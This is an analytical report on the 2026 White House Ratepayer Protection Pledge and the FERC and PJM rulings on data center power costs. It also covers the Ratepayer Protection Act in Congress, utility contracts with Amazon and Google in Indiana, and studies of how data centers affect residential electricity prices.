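FERC has had more success with voluntary curtailment. In June, in a separate case about data centers beside power plants, it accepted certain terms for three new transmission services, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). One is a temporary, interruptible service for use while upgrades are under construction. The other two let a customer contract for a fixed number of megawatts, one guaranteed and the other interruptible. For example, a 500 MW data center beside a 400 MW plant could reserve 100 MW from the grid.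 If the plant failed, the data center would have to reduce its demand or run backup generators, but PJM would not have to build for the full 500 MW. In its June show cause order, FERC asked PJM to justify not offering such services to flexible data centers elsewhere on the grid.

FERC is also moving toward rules on data centers' electrical behavior. On July 16 it directed the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, to address the risks from large computing sites. In October NERC asked FERC to approve new registration categories for the sites' owners and operators. The new categories could give federal regulators a more direct way to prevent sudden disconnections like the one in Northern Virginia in July, though they would not determine who pays for power.

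On November 19, FERC also approved protective arrangements that the Indiana utility NIPSCO had brought to it, authorizing contracts between NIPSCO and its separate generating company.

### PJM's special purchase of power plants

PJM's other response to the shortage was to buy capacity from new plants under long contracts, which the White House and the region's governors had sought in January. PJM filed its plan for this "reliability backstop procurement" on July 31. The starting target was the 6,831 MW shortfall from the July auction. Contracts could last up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, the American Public Power Association reported. That ceiling is almost exactly the price PJM had simulated for the July auction without a cap. At that price, the whole 6,831 MW would cost

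6,831 MW × $555 per MW-day × 365 days = $1.38 billion a year

PJM planned to avoid buying capacity twice by subtracting new plants that already had contracts or appeared in approved utility plans. It would also subtract the demand of large sites that committed to reducing their use, according to PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026).

The plan exempted utilities that supply their own capacity outside the auction. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Fact Sheet* also describes two narrow opt-outs. One was for utilities that states don't regulate and that had no way to assign the cost to the right customers. The other was for areas that met their needs through state-legislated programs to reduce peak demand. The first opt-out suggests that PJM expected everyone else to pass the cost on to data centers through state-approved rates. Without suitable rates, households could end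 up paying for plants that PJM bought because of data centers.

FERC had doubts about this part of the plan. On September 29 it accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months and ordered further written arguments on how to divide the cost, when transmission owners could leave the arrangement, and how much collateral power suppliers must post. It encouraged PJM to file a new version instead of waiting for that process to finish.

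PJM had planned to accept offers from September 30 to October 21 but had to postpone. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess", according to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026).

By early November, PJM had revised its plan, and the planned purchase had become much smaller. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated PJM might seek as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large-load demand. At the price ceiling, 630 MW would cost about $128 million a year. PJM had not yet bought any capacity at that point, and no result had appeared by early December.

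If the new forecasts are right, a smaller purchase benefits customers by reducing the risk of 15-year contracts for unneeded plants. It also suggests that the earlier forecasts were too high. The July auction price was based on those forecasts, and some of the demand that helped push it to the cap may never appear. Customers will start paying that price in June 2028.

If the new forecasts are too low, PJM will have bought too little capacity and the shortage will return. A utility that expects to pay for the demand it predicts has a good reason to leave out doubtful projects, but it may also leave out some real ones.

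### What this means for the draft's promises

The October ruling made the draft's voluntary curtailment clause more valuable than it had seemed in February, because PJM wouldn't need the authority to force cuts on a data center that had agreed to them by contract. But the signed Pledge omitted that clause, so PJM has no general promise from the companies to curtail. States can require curtailment, as Texas has, but PJM covers many states. In a regional shortage, data centers in a state with such a rule could lose power while similar ones across the border kept running.

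The draft's generation clause did not protect other customers if a plant opened later than its data center, and PJM's plan would have provided much of that protection. In September, PJM (2026) told Maryland's consumer advocate that its proposed exclusion would begin with the auction scheduled for December 2026, which covers the year starting in June 2029. Without FERC's approval, uncovered new data centers can still count toward the auction price.

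Regulators have made the most progress on speeding up grid connections. Besides the June orders, FERC approved a faster connection process for up to ten large power plant projects a year, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). PJM began taking applications on July 31, Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* reports.

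None of these changes depends on signing the Pledge, and FERC could hardly reserve faster service for signatories, since the law forbids undue discrimination. The draft offered companies faster connection in exchange for their commitments. They now stand to get much of it anyway, so the administration has less to offer in return for stricter promises.

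## More signatories and a bill in Congress, July to December 2026

While PJM and FERC argued over the grid's rules, the White House recruited more signers for the Pledge and members of Congress tried to write part of it into law. On July 23, 2026, the White House announced that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers, according to Boak and Daly's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026). The utilities included Duke Energy, American Electric Power and Southern Company, and the developers included Equinix and Digital Realty, which rent out space in their data centers. Most of the other 105 companies were probably rural electric cooperatives, the largest group on the White House's current list.

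The White House now claims more than 300 organizations as signatories in *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*. The number of independent companies is smaller, because the list counts American Electric Power and seven of its subsidiaries separately. It also includes trade groups such as the American Public Power Association, which can't commit their members to a rate.

All 23 governors were Republicans, according to *Amid rising energy costs, Trump pushes data centers to pay more* (Guillén, Wittenberg and Acharya, 2026). They had a political reason to sign. In a Politico poll that month, 41 percent of Americans opposed having a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28 percent in January, while support had fallen from 37 to 24 percent. Trump told the governors and executives at the event, "You have to convince your community."

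### What the new signers promised

The White House has published one list of five commitments, written for companies that need power for data centers, but no separate text for utilities, developers or governors. The EPA, which hosted the event, announced only that the expansion "extends those obligations" to them (EPA, 2026).

The commitments suit developers because they buy power and connect buildings to the grid. Developers' signatures also partly fill the gap left when the clause on leased data centers was dropped from the draft. If OpenAI rents a building from a developer that signed, the developer has promised to pay for its power supply. The Pledge doesn't explain how landlord and tenant would divide the cost.

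A utility usually receives these payments, so most of the commitments make little sense for one. It could most usefully promise to propose separate rates for data centers, demand enough collateral, and not ask regulators to make households cover any shortfall. An investor-owned utility would still need its state commission's approval. Most cooperatives and city-owned utilities set their own rates, so their boards could turn the Pledge into binding prices without waiting for a regulator, and in that respect a small cooperative's signature may matter more than Duke's.

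Governors can propose laws but don't approve rates. Signing changed little for some of them. Texas, for example, already required large customers to pay connection costs when Governor Greg Abbott signed.

### What it means to cover 80 percent

The White House claims that the signers "cover" roughly 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, and that this protects 263 million people when a data center opens nearby. It doesn't explain the calculation. Presumably, officials added up the electricity that the signing utilities and cooperatives deliver. If so, the figure measures how many customers have a utility that signed, not how many are protected from higher bills.

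Exelon, for example, signed. Its subsidiary ComEd serves the Chicago area, where the price of default supply jumped in June 2025. ComEd buys that power and passes the cost on to customers. Even if Exelon kept any promise it made about grid upgrades, its customers would still pay PJM's capacity price, which the auctions have already set through May 2029.

In Texas, the signers include Oncor, which delivers electricity but doesn't sell it to households. In the Texas model by Zhou and colleagues, about two-thirds of the increase for households came from wholesale prices, which a delivery company doesn't control.

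The White House seemed to recognize part of this problem. On the day of the announcement, its spokesperson Taylor Rogers complained that PJM had not carried out the principles the administration and the region's governors had agreed on in January, Boak and Daly reported. Trump still promised that bills would "actually come down". The consultancy ICF had recently projected that growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030.

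Households outside the 80 percent, whose utilities never signed, may still be better protected than those inside it if they live in a state with a strict tariff or law.

### Duke Energy in North Carolina

On the day of the announcement, North Carolina Governor Josh Stein, a Democrat who had not signed the Pledge, and Attorney General Jeff Jackson called on Duke Energy, the state's largest electric utility, to make its promise under the Pledge legally binding. "A promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina," Jackson said. He and Stein wanted the state's utilities commission to approve a large-load tariff, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally binding*.

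At the time, Duke's subsidiary Duke Energy Carolinas was seeking to raise residential rates. It had first asked for an 18 percent increase, then reduced the request to about 11.6 percent. That week it reached a settlement with several parties, including the state agency that represents customers in rate cases. The attorney general's office calculated that the settlement would raise residential rates by about 9.5 percent over two years. Jackson refused to join because he considered the increase too high.

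Duke described the same settlement as an average increase of 3.7 percent a year, or about 7.5 percent over two years. That average includes industrial customers, so both figures can be right, but they imply that households would face a larger increase than Duke's customers as a whole. A $150 monthly household bill would rise by about $14 by the end of the two years. Duke's second North Carolina utility, Duke Energy Progress, was separately seeking about 15 percent more from residential customers. Jackson argued that this request included nearly $960 million in unnecessary costs.

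Duke attributes its spending on plants and lines to manufacturing and population growth as well as data centers, and McLaughlin doesn't estimate the data centers' share. The increases therefore don't show that Duke was already breaking the Pledge, and a strict tariff might have prevented only a small part of them.

If the commission approved the settlement, the new household rates would start on January 1, 2027. For data centers, the settlement only required Duke to take part in a fast-track process to develop new rates. Duke said it supported the principle that data centers should pay the costs of serving them. On July 23 it announced a framework under which data centers would make long-term commitments, fund their connections and provide financial protection in case they canceled or shrank a project. These are standard terms in large-load tariffs, so the company and the state seemed to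 agree on much of the substance. They had yet to settle the numbers that determine how much risk other customers carry, such as the minimum payment and the amount of collateral.

Jackson thought the signature would help with this, because regulators could now press Duke to repeat its promise "in writing, where it can be enforced". But Matthew Freedman, an attorney for the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that technology companies that had signed the Pledge were opposing state legislation to protect customers from data center costs. Freedman was their opponent in that dispute, and a company can support a principle while objecting to a particular bill. Still, four of the original signers had opposed the settlement behind AEP Ohio's tariff before the Pledge existed, and by Freedman's account signing it had not ended that kind of opposition.

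### The Ratepayer Protection Act

On June 18, Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced H.R. 9340, the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which lists federal standards for utilities. State commissions must consider each standard in a public proceeding and decide whether to adopt it.

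The bill would add a standard that a utility's rate for a large customer should recover the "full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve that customer, even if the customer ends its contract or stops buying power. Under the standard, the utility should also require a financial guarantee or a contribution to cover the cost before it builds the upgrade.

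As written, this is stricter than many existing tariffs. If a utility built capacity for a data center that then used little of it, a rate that met the federal standard would have to recover the whole cost from the data center, including the part that an 85 percent minimum payment leaves to other customers. The financial guarantee would also leave less room for collateral discounts for companies with good credit, which expose other customers if such a company fails, although the bill doesn't specify the form of the guarantee.

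The standard has limits even where a state adopts it. It applies only to new contracts for sites with a peak demand of at least 100 MW, while AEP Ohio's and Dominion's rules start at 25 MW and Oregon's at 20 MW. It covers the cost of upgrades but not increases in market prices, such as those in PJM's capacity auctions. It also requires a data center to pay only the incremental cost, so the data center would not have to help pay for the existing grid unless the state asked for more.

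Commissions would have one year to begin considering the standard and two years to decide, but many would not have to consider it. The bill exempts a utility if its state has already adopted a comparable standard for it, held a proceeding to consider one, or voted on one in the legislature. The text doesn't require that vote to succeed, so utilities could be exempt even where the legislature rejected such a standard. Half the states already had a large-load tariff by September, so the bill would mostly affect the states and utilities that had done the least. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change already under way (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

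### From large loads to data centers

As introduced, the bill covered any non-residential customer above 100 MW, including steel mills and aluminum smelters. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026) narrowed this to sites that use electricity primarily for data storage and computing. Davidson's *House committee narrows data center energy bill* (2026) noted that the change could annoy technology companies and give them grounds to sue. Google and Microsoft had backed the bill, but the industry wanted the same treatment as other large power users. Its lobbyists objected to the new text by the next day, according to Davidson's *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026).

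The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) agrees that customers of 100 MW or more should pay for their upgrades, but objects to singling out data centers. The objection is fair under the principle of cost causation, because a 150 MW smelter and a 150 MW data center might need the same substation, and other customers lose the same amount if either doesn't pay. However, a rule limited to data centers would cover nearly all the new demand PJM expects by 2030, without making factories more expensive to build.

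The House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved the bill 52-0 on July 21. Castor told colleagues that electric bills had risen by more than 18 percent on average in a year and a half (Castor, *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks July 21 2026*). The EIA's average residential price rose far less in 2025, by 4 percent, though the periods differ. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, argued that Congress was in a unique position to stand up for families after hearing from technology companies, utilities and regulators (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026).

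Many supporters wanted to protect the construction boom as well as household budgets. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a companion bill, S. 5028, in July. He warned that if people expected every new data center to raise their bills, communities would reject the projects and China would gain ground. These concerns may help explain why the bill requires so little of the states. Supporters could tell voters that data centers should pay their own way without making them much harder to build.

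Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought neither the bill nor the Pledge would change what utilities and regulators did. He compared both to "thoughts and prayers" and called for more competition in electricity supply. His criticism of the bill's enforcement is accurate, but he may undervalue the hearings. A commission that had never examined its data center rates would have to do so in public, and consumer advocates could use the federal standard to argue for better terms. Both would help most in states where commissions had been approving contracts in short orders with little analysis.

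### The Senate

The House passed the bill 417-3 on September 16 under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The next day, Husted asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, objected and offered his own bill with mandatory requirements. Ohio's other Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, objected to Heinrich's bill, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

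Heinrich's bill would direct FERC to write rules requiring large customers to pay for the grid upgrades they need, according to the Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate as lawmakers take final votes* (2026). Companies that paid would receive reliable transmission service in return. FERC rejected much of PJM's plan in October partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority over retail customers. Congress can change that division of authority, so a statute like Heinrich's could do what neither FERC nor the Pledge can do now. States would probably resist losing control, and some already have stricter rules than FERC might write.

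On September 30 Republicans tried again. The vote to take up the House bill was 57-43, three short of the 60 needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats voted in favor: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, and both Georgia senators, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock.

Senate Republican leader John Thune concluded that Democrats simply wanted to deny Republicans a win before the election. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted to make data centers cover their costs by law. Both explanations were partly true. Almost every House Democrat had voted for the same weak text two weeks earlier, so its weakness alone doesn't explain the result. Husted was in a close race against Sherrod Brown, whose ads called him the "face of data centers", and the Associated Press reported that Democrats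 knew a new law could help him. But Republicans needed seven Democratic votes in the Senate, which gave Democrats there, unlike those in the House, a reason to hold out for a stronger bill.

### A national moratorium

On June 24, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, called for a national moratorium on data center construction (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). His call overshadowed a subcommittee vote that day on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which he dismissed, along with other bills, as "not nearly enough" (E&E News, *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*). A week later, Siegel and Portuondo found little support in Congress for a moratorium (2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*).

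Pallone then softened his position. At the July committee meeting he supported the bill and said that the country "may need" a moratorium if Congress didn't set sufficient guardrails. By the end of the month he was threatening a moratorium if Democrats won the House, according to Siegel's *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (2026). Also in July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order banning the construction of large data centers in the state for a year.

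A moratorium is the only one of these proposals that would directly affect market prices. If PJM could remove unbuilt data centers from its forecasts, future auctions would probably cost less. But PJM has already held its auctions through May 2029, so most of the savings would come after that. A moratorium would also stop data centers that would have lowered other customers' bills.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Effect on grid upgrade costs | Effect on capacity prices |
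|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | State commissions, which could decline | Data centers pay if the state adopts the standard | None directly |
| Heinrich's bill | FERC | Large customers pay | None among the reported terms |
| Pallone's moratorium | Congress | Fewer new upgrades | Slower increases, mostly after May 2029 |

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to a Newsweek analysis cited in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026), 41 ballot measures across ten states concerned data centers, and the members of Congress who had most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. This doesn't prove that they lost because of data centers. If most of them were Republicans, many could have lost in a bad year for their party whatever their views.

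The Ratepayer Protection Act had not become law by early December. PolicyRisk, a service that tracks bills, lists no roll call on it after the Senate vote of September 30. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it expires and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

They would start with Pallone in line to lead the House energy committee and with Democrats deciding which bills reach the Senate floor. A mandatory bill is therefore more likely to get a vote than it was in September. It would probably still need some Republican support to reach 60 votes in the Senate. It would also need Trump's signature, because neither chamber is close to the two-thirds majority required to override a veto, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This makes a national moratorium very unlikely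 while Trump is president. But he might find it awkward to veto a bill that required companies to do what they had promised him in March.

The Senate planned to vote on November 9 on a White House-backed package to speed up permits for energy projects. MIT Technology Review reported that Democrats might prefer to wait and renegotiate it in the new Congress. If they do, they could ask for mandatory payments from data centers in exchange for faster permits. The draft compact proposed a similar exchange, offering companies faster grid connections in return for their promises.

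With control of the committees, Democrats can open inquiries and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. They could demand the confidential contracts between utilities and data centers, which would help determine whether households are paying part of the data centers' costs. Martin and Peskoe could not settle that question from public records.

The elections may affect rates sooner in Georgia, where Democrats won control of the Public Service Commission for the first time in 30 years. Georgia Power signed the Pledge in July, and the commission, which approves its rates, can make the company's commitments binding without waiting for Congress.

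## What companies did and what new studies found, March to December 2026

No law requires companies to keep the Pledge, so the best evidence of whether the signers are keeping it is their data centers' contracts and power projects. Several of the deals that match the Pledge were made before it.

### Amazon and Google in Indiana

Amazon signed a contract with the Indiana utility NIPSCO on September 18, 2025, almost five months before news of the draft compact. State regulators approved it on June 17, 2026. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026) summarizes a NIPSCO witness's description of the terms. Amazon's data centers will start taking power in January 2027, and their demand may reach 2,400 MW by the end of 2032. The contract lasts 15 years, and Amazon's parent company guarantees it.

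NIPSCO's separate generating company will build 3,000 MW of power plants for Amazon, 25 percent more than the data centers' maximum demand. Amazon will pay a fixed charge for this capacity, plus the cost of energy. If construction costs more than a confidential limit, Amazon and the generating company share the extra cost, and NIPSCO's investors, not its other customers, bear the remaining risk.

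Amazon will also pay for its use of NIPSCO's existing system. NIPSCO expects to return about $1 billion of these payments to other customers over the 15 years, or about $67 million a year, as a separate credit on their bills. A 2,400 MW site running constantly would use 21 million MWh a year, so Amazon would contribute about $3 per MWh. In the earlier example, the owner contributed $25 per MWh to lower other customers' price from $100 to $95.

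These terms go further than the Pledge, which doesn't clearly require companies to pay anything toward the existing grid. But they fall short of the Pledge's call for new or additive power, because NIPSCO will buy capacity for Amazon from an existing power plant until the new plants open. During that time, other buyers in the region will have less capacity to choose from, which can raise the price they pay.

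The Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, opposed the contract, calling it a "sweetheart deal" in *Citizen Power* (2026). But the state's official advocate for utility customers and a group of industrial customers supported a settlement. NIPSCO has since also signed an agreement with Alphabet, Google's parent company. One of the utility's leaders, writing in Fortune (2026), expected the two deals to return $1.4 billion to existing customers.

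Google's contract with another Indiana utility, AES Indiana, is a better test of the Pledge because the utility filed it on April 23, seven weeks after the signing. According to AES Indiana's *HEA 1007 filing ensures that Google pays for 100 percent* (2026), Google will pay for all the energy its Monrovia data center uses and all the new infrastructure it needs, which will cost about $1.3 billion. The utility says the deal aligns with the Pledge. It also says a 2025 state law requires utilities to show that large customers fully fund what they need. Google would therefore probably have had to accept similar terms without the Pledge.

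AES Indiana says regulators approved the deal on October 7. They found that Google would cover at least 100 percent of the incremental cost of serving it, according to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*. AES Indiana will add solar power and batteries to the grid for the project. The batteries will help at peak times but don't produce energy, so a data center that runs all night will also need power from other plants.

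AES Indiana projects that existing customers will save $770 million over 15 years if Google uses as much power as it forecasts. If Google uses only the contract's minimum, its contribution to fixed costs falls to about $300 million. Divided equally among the utility's 530,000 customers, these amounts would come to $97 each per year in the first case and $38 in the second. Households would probably receive less than these averages because large businesses use far more power.

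The Citizens Action Coalition disputed the claim that Google would pay for everything. In June, the group's *IURC Must Prioritize Public Interest in AES Indiana Data Center Proposal* (2026) asked regulators to make Google pay for all network upgrades, even if its data center closed early. The group also wanted AES Indiana to disclose the contract's length, its rates and which Alphabet subsidiary had signed it, because the subsidiary's identity affects how much other customers could lose if that company failed.

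The dispute over upgrades continued after the approval. Paullin (2026), in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, reported an expert's view that local grid projects are fairly easy to trace to one data center, but that it is harder to tell who benefits from regional upgrades. The phrase "100 percent of new infrastructure" can therefore be accurate for the substation but omit part of the cost of regional lines.

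### Deals by the other signers

Google's statement on the day of the signing, *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Corio, 2026), cited a framework from early 2025 for guaranteeing payments to utilities and a special tariff that Google had introduced in 2024. Google had also agreed to provide capacity to Indiana Michigan Power and to reduce its demand under a custom program. The utility sought approval for that contract in July 2025, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026). The Pledge has no clause on curtailing demand, so Google had committed to more in this respect under the older contract.

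Meta's clearest new deal is in Wisconsin, where regulators approved a special contract in May for Alliant Energy to supply a Meta data center. The Edison Electric Institute's *Electric companies stepping up to protect customers amid data center buildout* says the contract won't affect residential customers. It also credits data centers and other large customers with enabling a five-year rate freeze at Alliant's utility in Iowa. The institute, which represents Alliant and other utilities, does not estimate what rates would have been otherwise.

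Other signers are building their own gas plants. In August 2026 the research firm CleanView reported that Amazon was developing a 7.6-gigawatt data center in West Texas, powered by gas and not connected to the grid. Thirty miles away, Microsoft is developing a similar site of about 2 gigawatts with Chevron. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes both projects and xAI's earlier use of unpermitted gas turbines near Memphis while it waited for a grid connection.

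The table lists projects by five of the seven original signers.

| Company and project | Timing | Power supply |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis | Started before the Pledge | Gas turbines on site until it could connect to the grid |
| Google, Indiana Michigan Power | Filed July 2025 | Google provides capacity to the utility |
| Amazon, NIPSCO | Signed September 2025, approved June 2026 | New plants, with capacity from an existing one at first |
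| Google, AES Indiana | Filed April 2026, approved October 2026 | New solar and batteries on the grid |
| Meta, Alliant in Wisconsin | Approved May 2026 | Utility supply under a special contract |
| Amazon, West Texas | Became public in August 2026 | 7.6 gigawatts of gas, off the grid |
| Microsoft and Chevron, West Texas | In development by September 2026 | About 2 gigawatts of gas, off the grid |

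The Pledge may have had little effect on even the later projects. AES Indiana had chosen its solar and battery projects through competitive bidding, which it could hardly have started and finished in the seven weeks before it filed. A 7.6-gigawatt site also takes more than a few months to plan. OpenAI's record is harder to follow because other companies develop many of its sites and may sign the utility contracts.

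The Texas gas plants satisfy the Pledge's commitment to "build, bring, or buy" new power and fit Trump's statement at the signing that companies would not take power from the grid. Pomerantz, who works for a utility watchdog group, says companies are moving off the grid mainly for speed, because a large data center may have to wait five to seven years for a connection. BloombergNEF estimates that emissions from US power generation would rise by 20 to 33 percent if companies built all the off-grid gas projects it tracks, though many of them are speculative.

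### Savings that may not reach customers

Even when a data center company pays everything it owes, its utility can keep part of the benefit. In October, *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (Jacobs, 2026) examined the utilities rather than the technology companies. Jacobs, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that utilities see data centers as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to increase their sales, investment and profits. Regulators are supposed to stop monopolies from overcharging customers, but he thought the early signs were poor, especially on power plant costs. He put the cost of meeting new demand in PJM at up to $9 billion a year, spread across everyone's bills, and called the protections adopted so far "half-measures".

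Indiana Michigan Power proposed spending more than $7 billion on generation for Amazon and Google data centers, a plan that could contradict the Pledge. Other customers would bear at least 39 percent of the plan's costs in 2030, according to an estimate by the Citizens Action Coalition, which opposes the plan, cited in Earthjustice's *Indiana Utility I&M Proposes More Than $7 Billion Generation Plan*. Their share would be higher before 2030, because the utility wanted to add a surcharge to bills while new plants were under construction. If the estimate is right, Amazon and Google would pay at most 61 percent. Leaders of the state legislature had said that data centers should pay at least 80 percent, and the Pledge says they should pay all of it.

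In November, Edward Burgess of Current Energy Group wrote that electricity rates should fall when sales grow faster than costs, but that some utilities calculate their rates from new, higher costs and old, lower sales (Burgess 2026, *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*).

The worked example shows how much this could matter. In the low-cost case, the average price is about $96 per MWh if regulators use the new costs and the new sales. If they divide the new costs of $1,150 million by the old sales of 10 million MWh, it is $115. The utility then sells 12 million MWh at that price and collects

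12 million MWh × $115 = $1,380 million

which is $230 million more than its costs. Other customers pay 15 percent more than before the data center arrived, even though it made the system cheaper per MWh. In practice, the mismatch would usually be smaller, since regulators rarely use entirely new costs with entirely old sales.

Utilities have a reason to be cautious about forecast sales. If regulators set the price at $96 and the data center never opens, a utility that has already built the lines and plant collects only about $958 million against costs of $1,100 million. It is safer to set rates cautiously and refund any surplus to customers later. The Citizens Action Coalition asked for such refunds in the Google case, and NIPSCO's bill credits for Amazon's payments work similarly.

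AES Indiana's rate case raises the same problem. In June, regulators allowed the utility to raise its rates by $71 million a year. The Citizens Action Coalition argued that AES Indiana had downplayed the chance of a large data center in its territory during the case. On September 2, the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) granted a rehearing. The coalition's program director called this "very unusual", according to Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026). If the commission now counts Google's payments, it could reduce the increase. The Pledge's five commitments concern what data centers pay and don't cover what utilities do with the money.

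### Who checks the promises

The Pledge has no official monitor. The outside website Inside the Suits tracks a separate set of promises that Amazon made on October 2, two days after the Senate blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act for the second time. Amazon said the prices it paid would cover the cost of its data centers' energy and grid upgrades. It also promised to publish its energy and water use each year, install cleaner backup generators at new sites and stop signing nondisclosure agreements with government agencies. *Amazon's data centre commitment* (Inside the Suits, 2026) notes that most of the statement describes what the company says it already does.

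The website lists the public records that could prove or disprove each promise. Utility filings show who pays for new lines and substations, and air permits show what kind of generators a site has. A single nondisclosure agreement with a county, dated after October 2, would disprove the statement's promise about such agreements. Amazon's first energy and water figures are due by October 2027. The website has no verdict yet on any of the promises.

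The same method could work for the Pledge where utility filings are open, but in Alabama they aren't. Pomerantz reports that Alabama Power redacted every key term and number from its data center contracts. The utility also proposed that each new contract take effect after a 45-day review unless regulators reject it.

### Why prices can't yet show an effect

The latest full year of federal price data is 2025, which ended two months before the signing. The 4 percent rise in residential prices that year shows the problem the Pledge was meant to solve, so it is useful only as a baseline.

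Prices later in 2026 won't be much help in judging the Pledge either. Amazon's data centers won't start taking power from NIPSCO until 2027, and PJM had set its capacity prices for 2026 and 2027 before the signing. Many households also have fixed-price contracts or rates that change only after a rate case. A fall in prices this year would more likely come from cheaper gas or mild weather, and a rise wouldn't prove that the companies had broken their promises.

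The effects of individual deals are also too small to see in a national average. Americans use about 4.2 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so the $67 million in annual credits from the Amazon contract equals less than 0.002 cents per kilowatt-hour. The credits could still be noticeable on a NIPSCO customer's bill. To measure their effect, a researcher would need to compare that bill with an estimate of what it would have been without Amazon.

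### Highways and electricity prices, 2015 to 2024

Two studies published after the Pledge tried to estimate such effects for data centers in general. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, June 2026) looked at past effects and estimated that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered its average residential electricity price by about 0.4 percent. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, and Bistline works at Watershed, a climate software company.

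The Berkeley Lab regression had already linked growing demand to lower average prices, but it couldn't rule out that developers chose states with cheap power. Watten and colleagues tried to solve this with an instrumental variable, something that affects where data centers go but has no other connection to electricity prices. They used the length of the interstate highways planned in each state in 1947. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often follow interstates, and the 1947 planners couldn't have known which states would have cheap electricity in 2024.

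The method has two steps. First, the researchers predict each state's data center capacity from its planned highway length, population, economic output and residential electricity sales. Then they estimate how the predicted capacity affects prices:

ln R = β₁ ln Q + β₂ asinh D + controls + ε

Here R is the revenue utilities receive from households, Q is the electricity households buy, and D is the predicted data center capacity. The function asinh behaves like a logarithm but allows for states with no data centers. The controls include population, economic output, region and year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Because the equation holds Q fixed, any change in R is a change in the average price. The estimate of β₂ is −0.035.

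The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95 percent confidence interval implies that 10 percent more capacity lowers the price by between 0.1 and 1.2 percent. Watten and colleagues also calculate that data centers lowered the average household's price by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, using their estimate for the whole decade. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is about half as large and would give a reduction of less than 3 percent.

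The result depends heavily on using planned highway length to predict data center capacity. A standard regression with the same regional controls finds almost no effect. Planned highway length is also a fairly weak predictor over the full decade, scoring 7.9 on a test where researchers usually want at least 10, though it scores 21.6 for 2019 to 2024. Watten and colleagues use a significance test that remains valid when the predictor is weak, but no test can prove that highway length affects prices only through data centers. Large states with long highways may also have more wind or cheaper gas, and the controls may not remove all of that difference.

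The study also can't settle whether costs cross state lines. Watten and colleagues found a small price increase in neighboring states, but it was not statistically significant, and the instrument performed very poorly in that test. The main data leave out households that buy energy and delivery from separate companies, which is common in PJM states such as Pennsylvania and Ohio. The study period ends before PJM's first very high capacity price reached customers in June 2025.

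An average can also hide differences among utilities. In slides for a Department of Energy review, Powell (2026) cites a University of Southern California study that linked the arrival of data centers to price increases of 0.6 percent at city-owned utilities and 0.4 percent at cooperatives. Watten and colleagues examined utility costs only at large investor-owned companies, which can spread those costs over more customers.

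Still, their explanation for falling prices is sound. It follows the logic of the worked example, and they add that even when a utility has to build new plants, those plants may cost less per MWh than the old average.

Watten and colleagues warn that tight supply could reverse this. Gas turbine manufacturers have long backlogs, transformers are scarce, and tariffs and delayed federal approvals have made solar and wind projects harder to build. The researchers suggest delaying new connections while the constraints last or charging data centers the inflated cost of expanding the grid. Prices could also rise if utilities build for data centers that never arrive.

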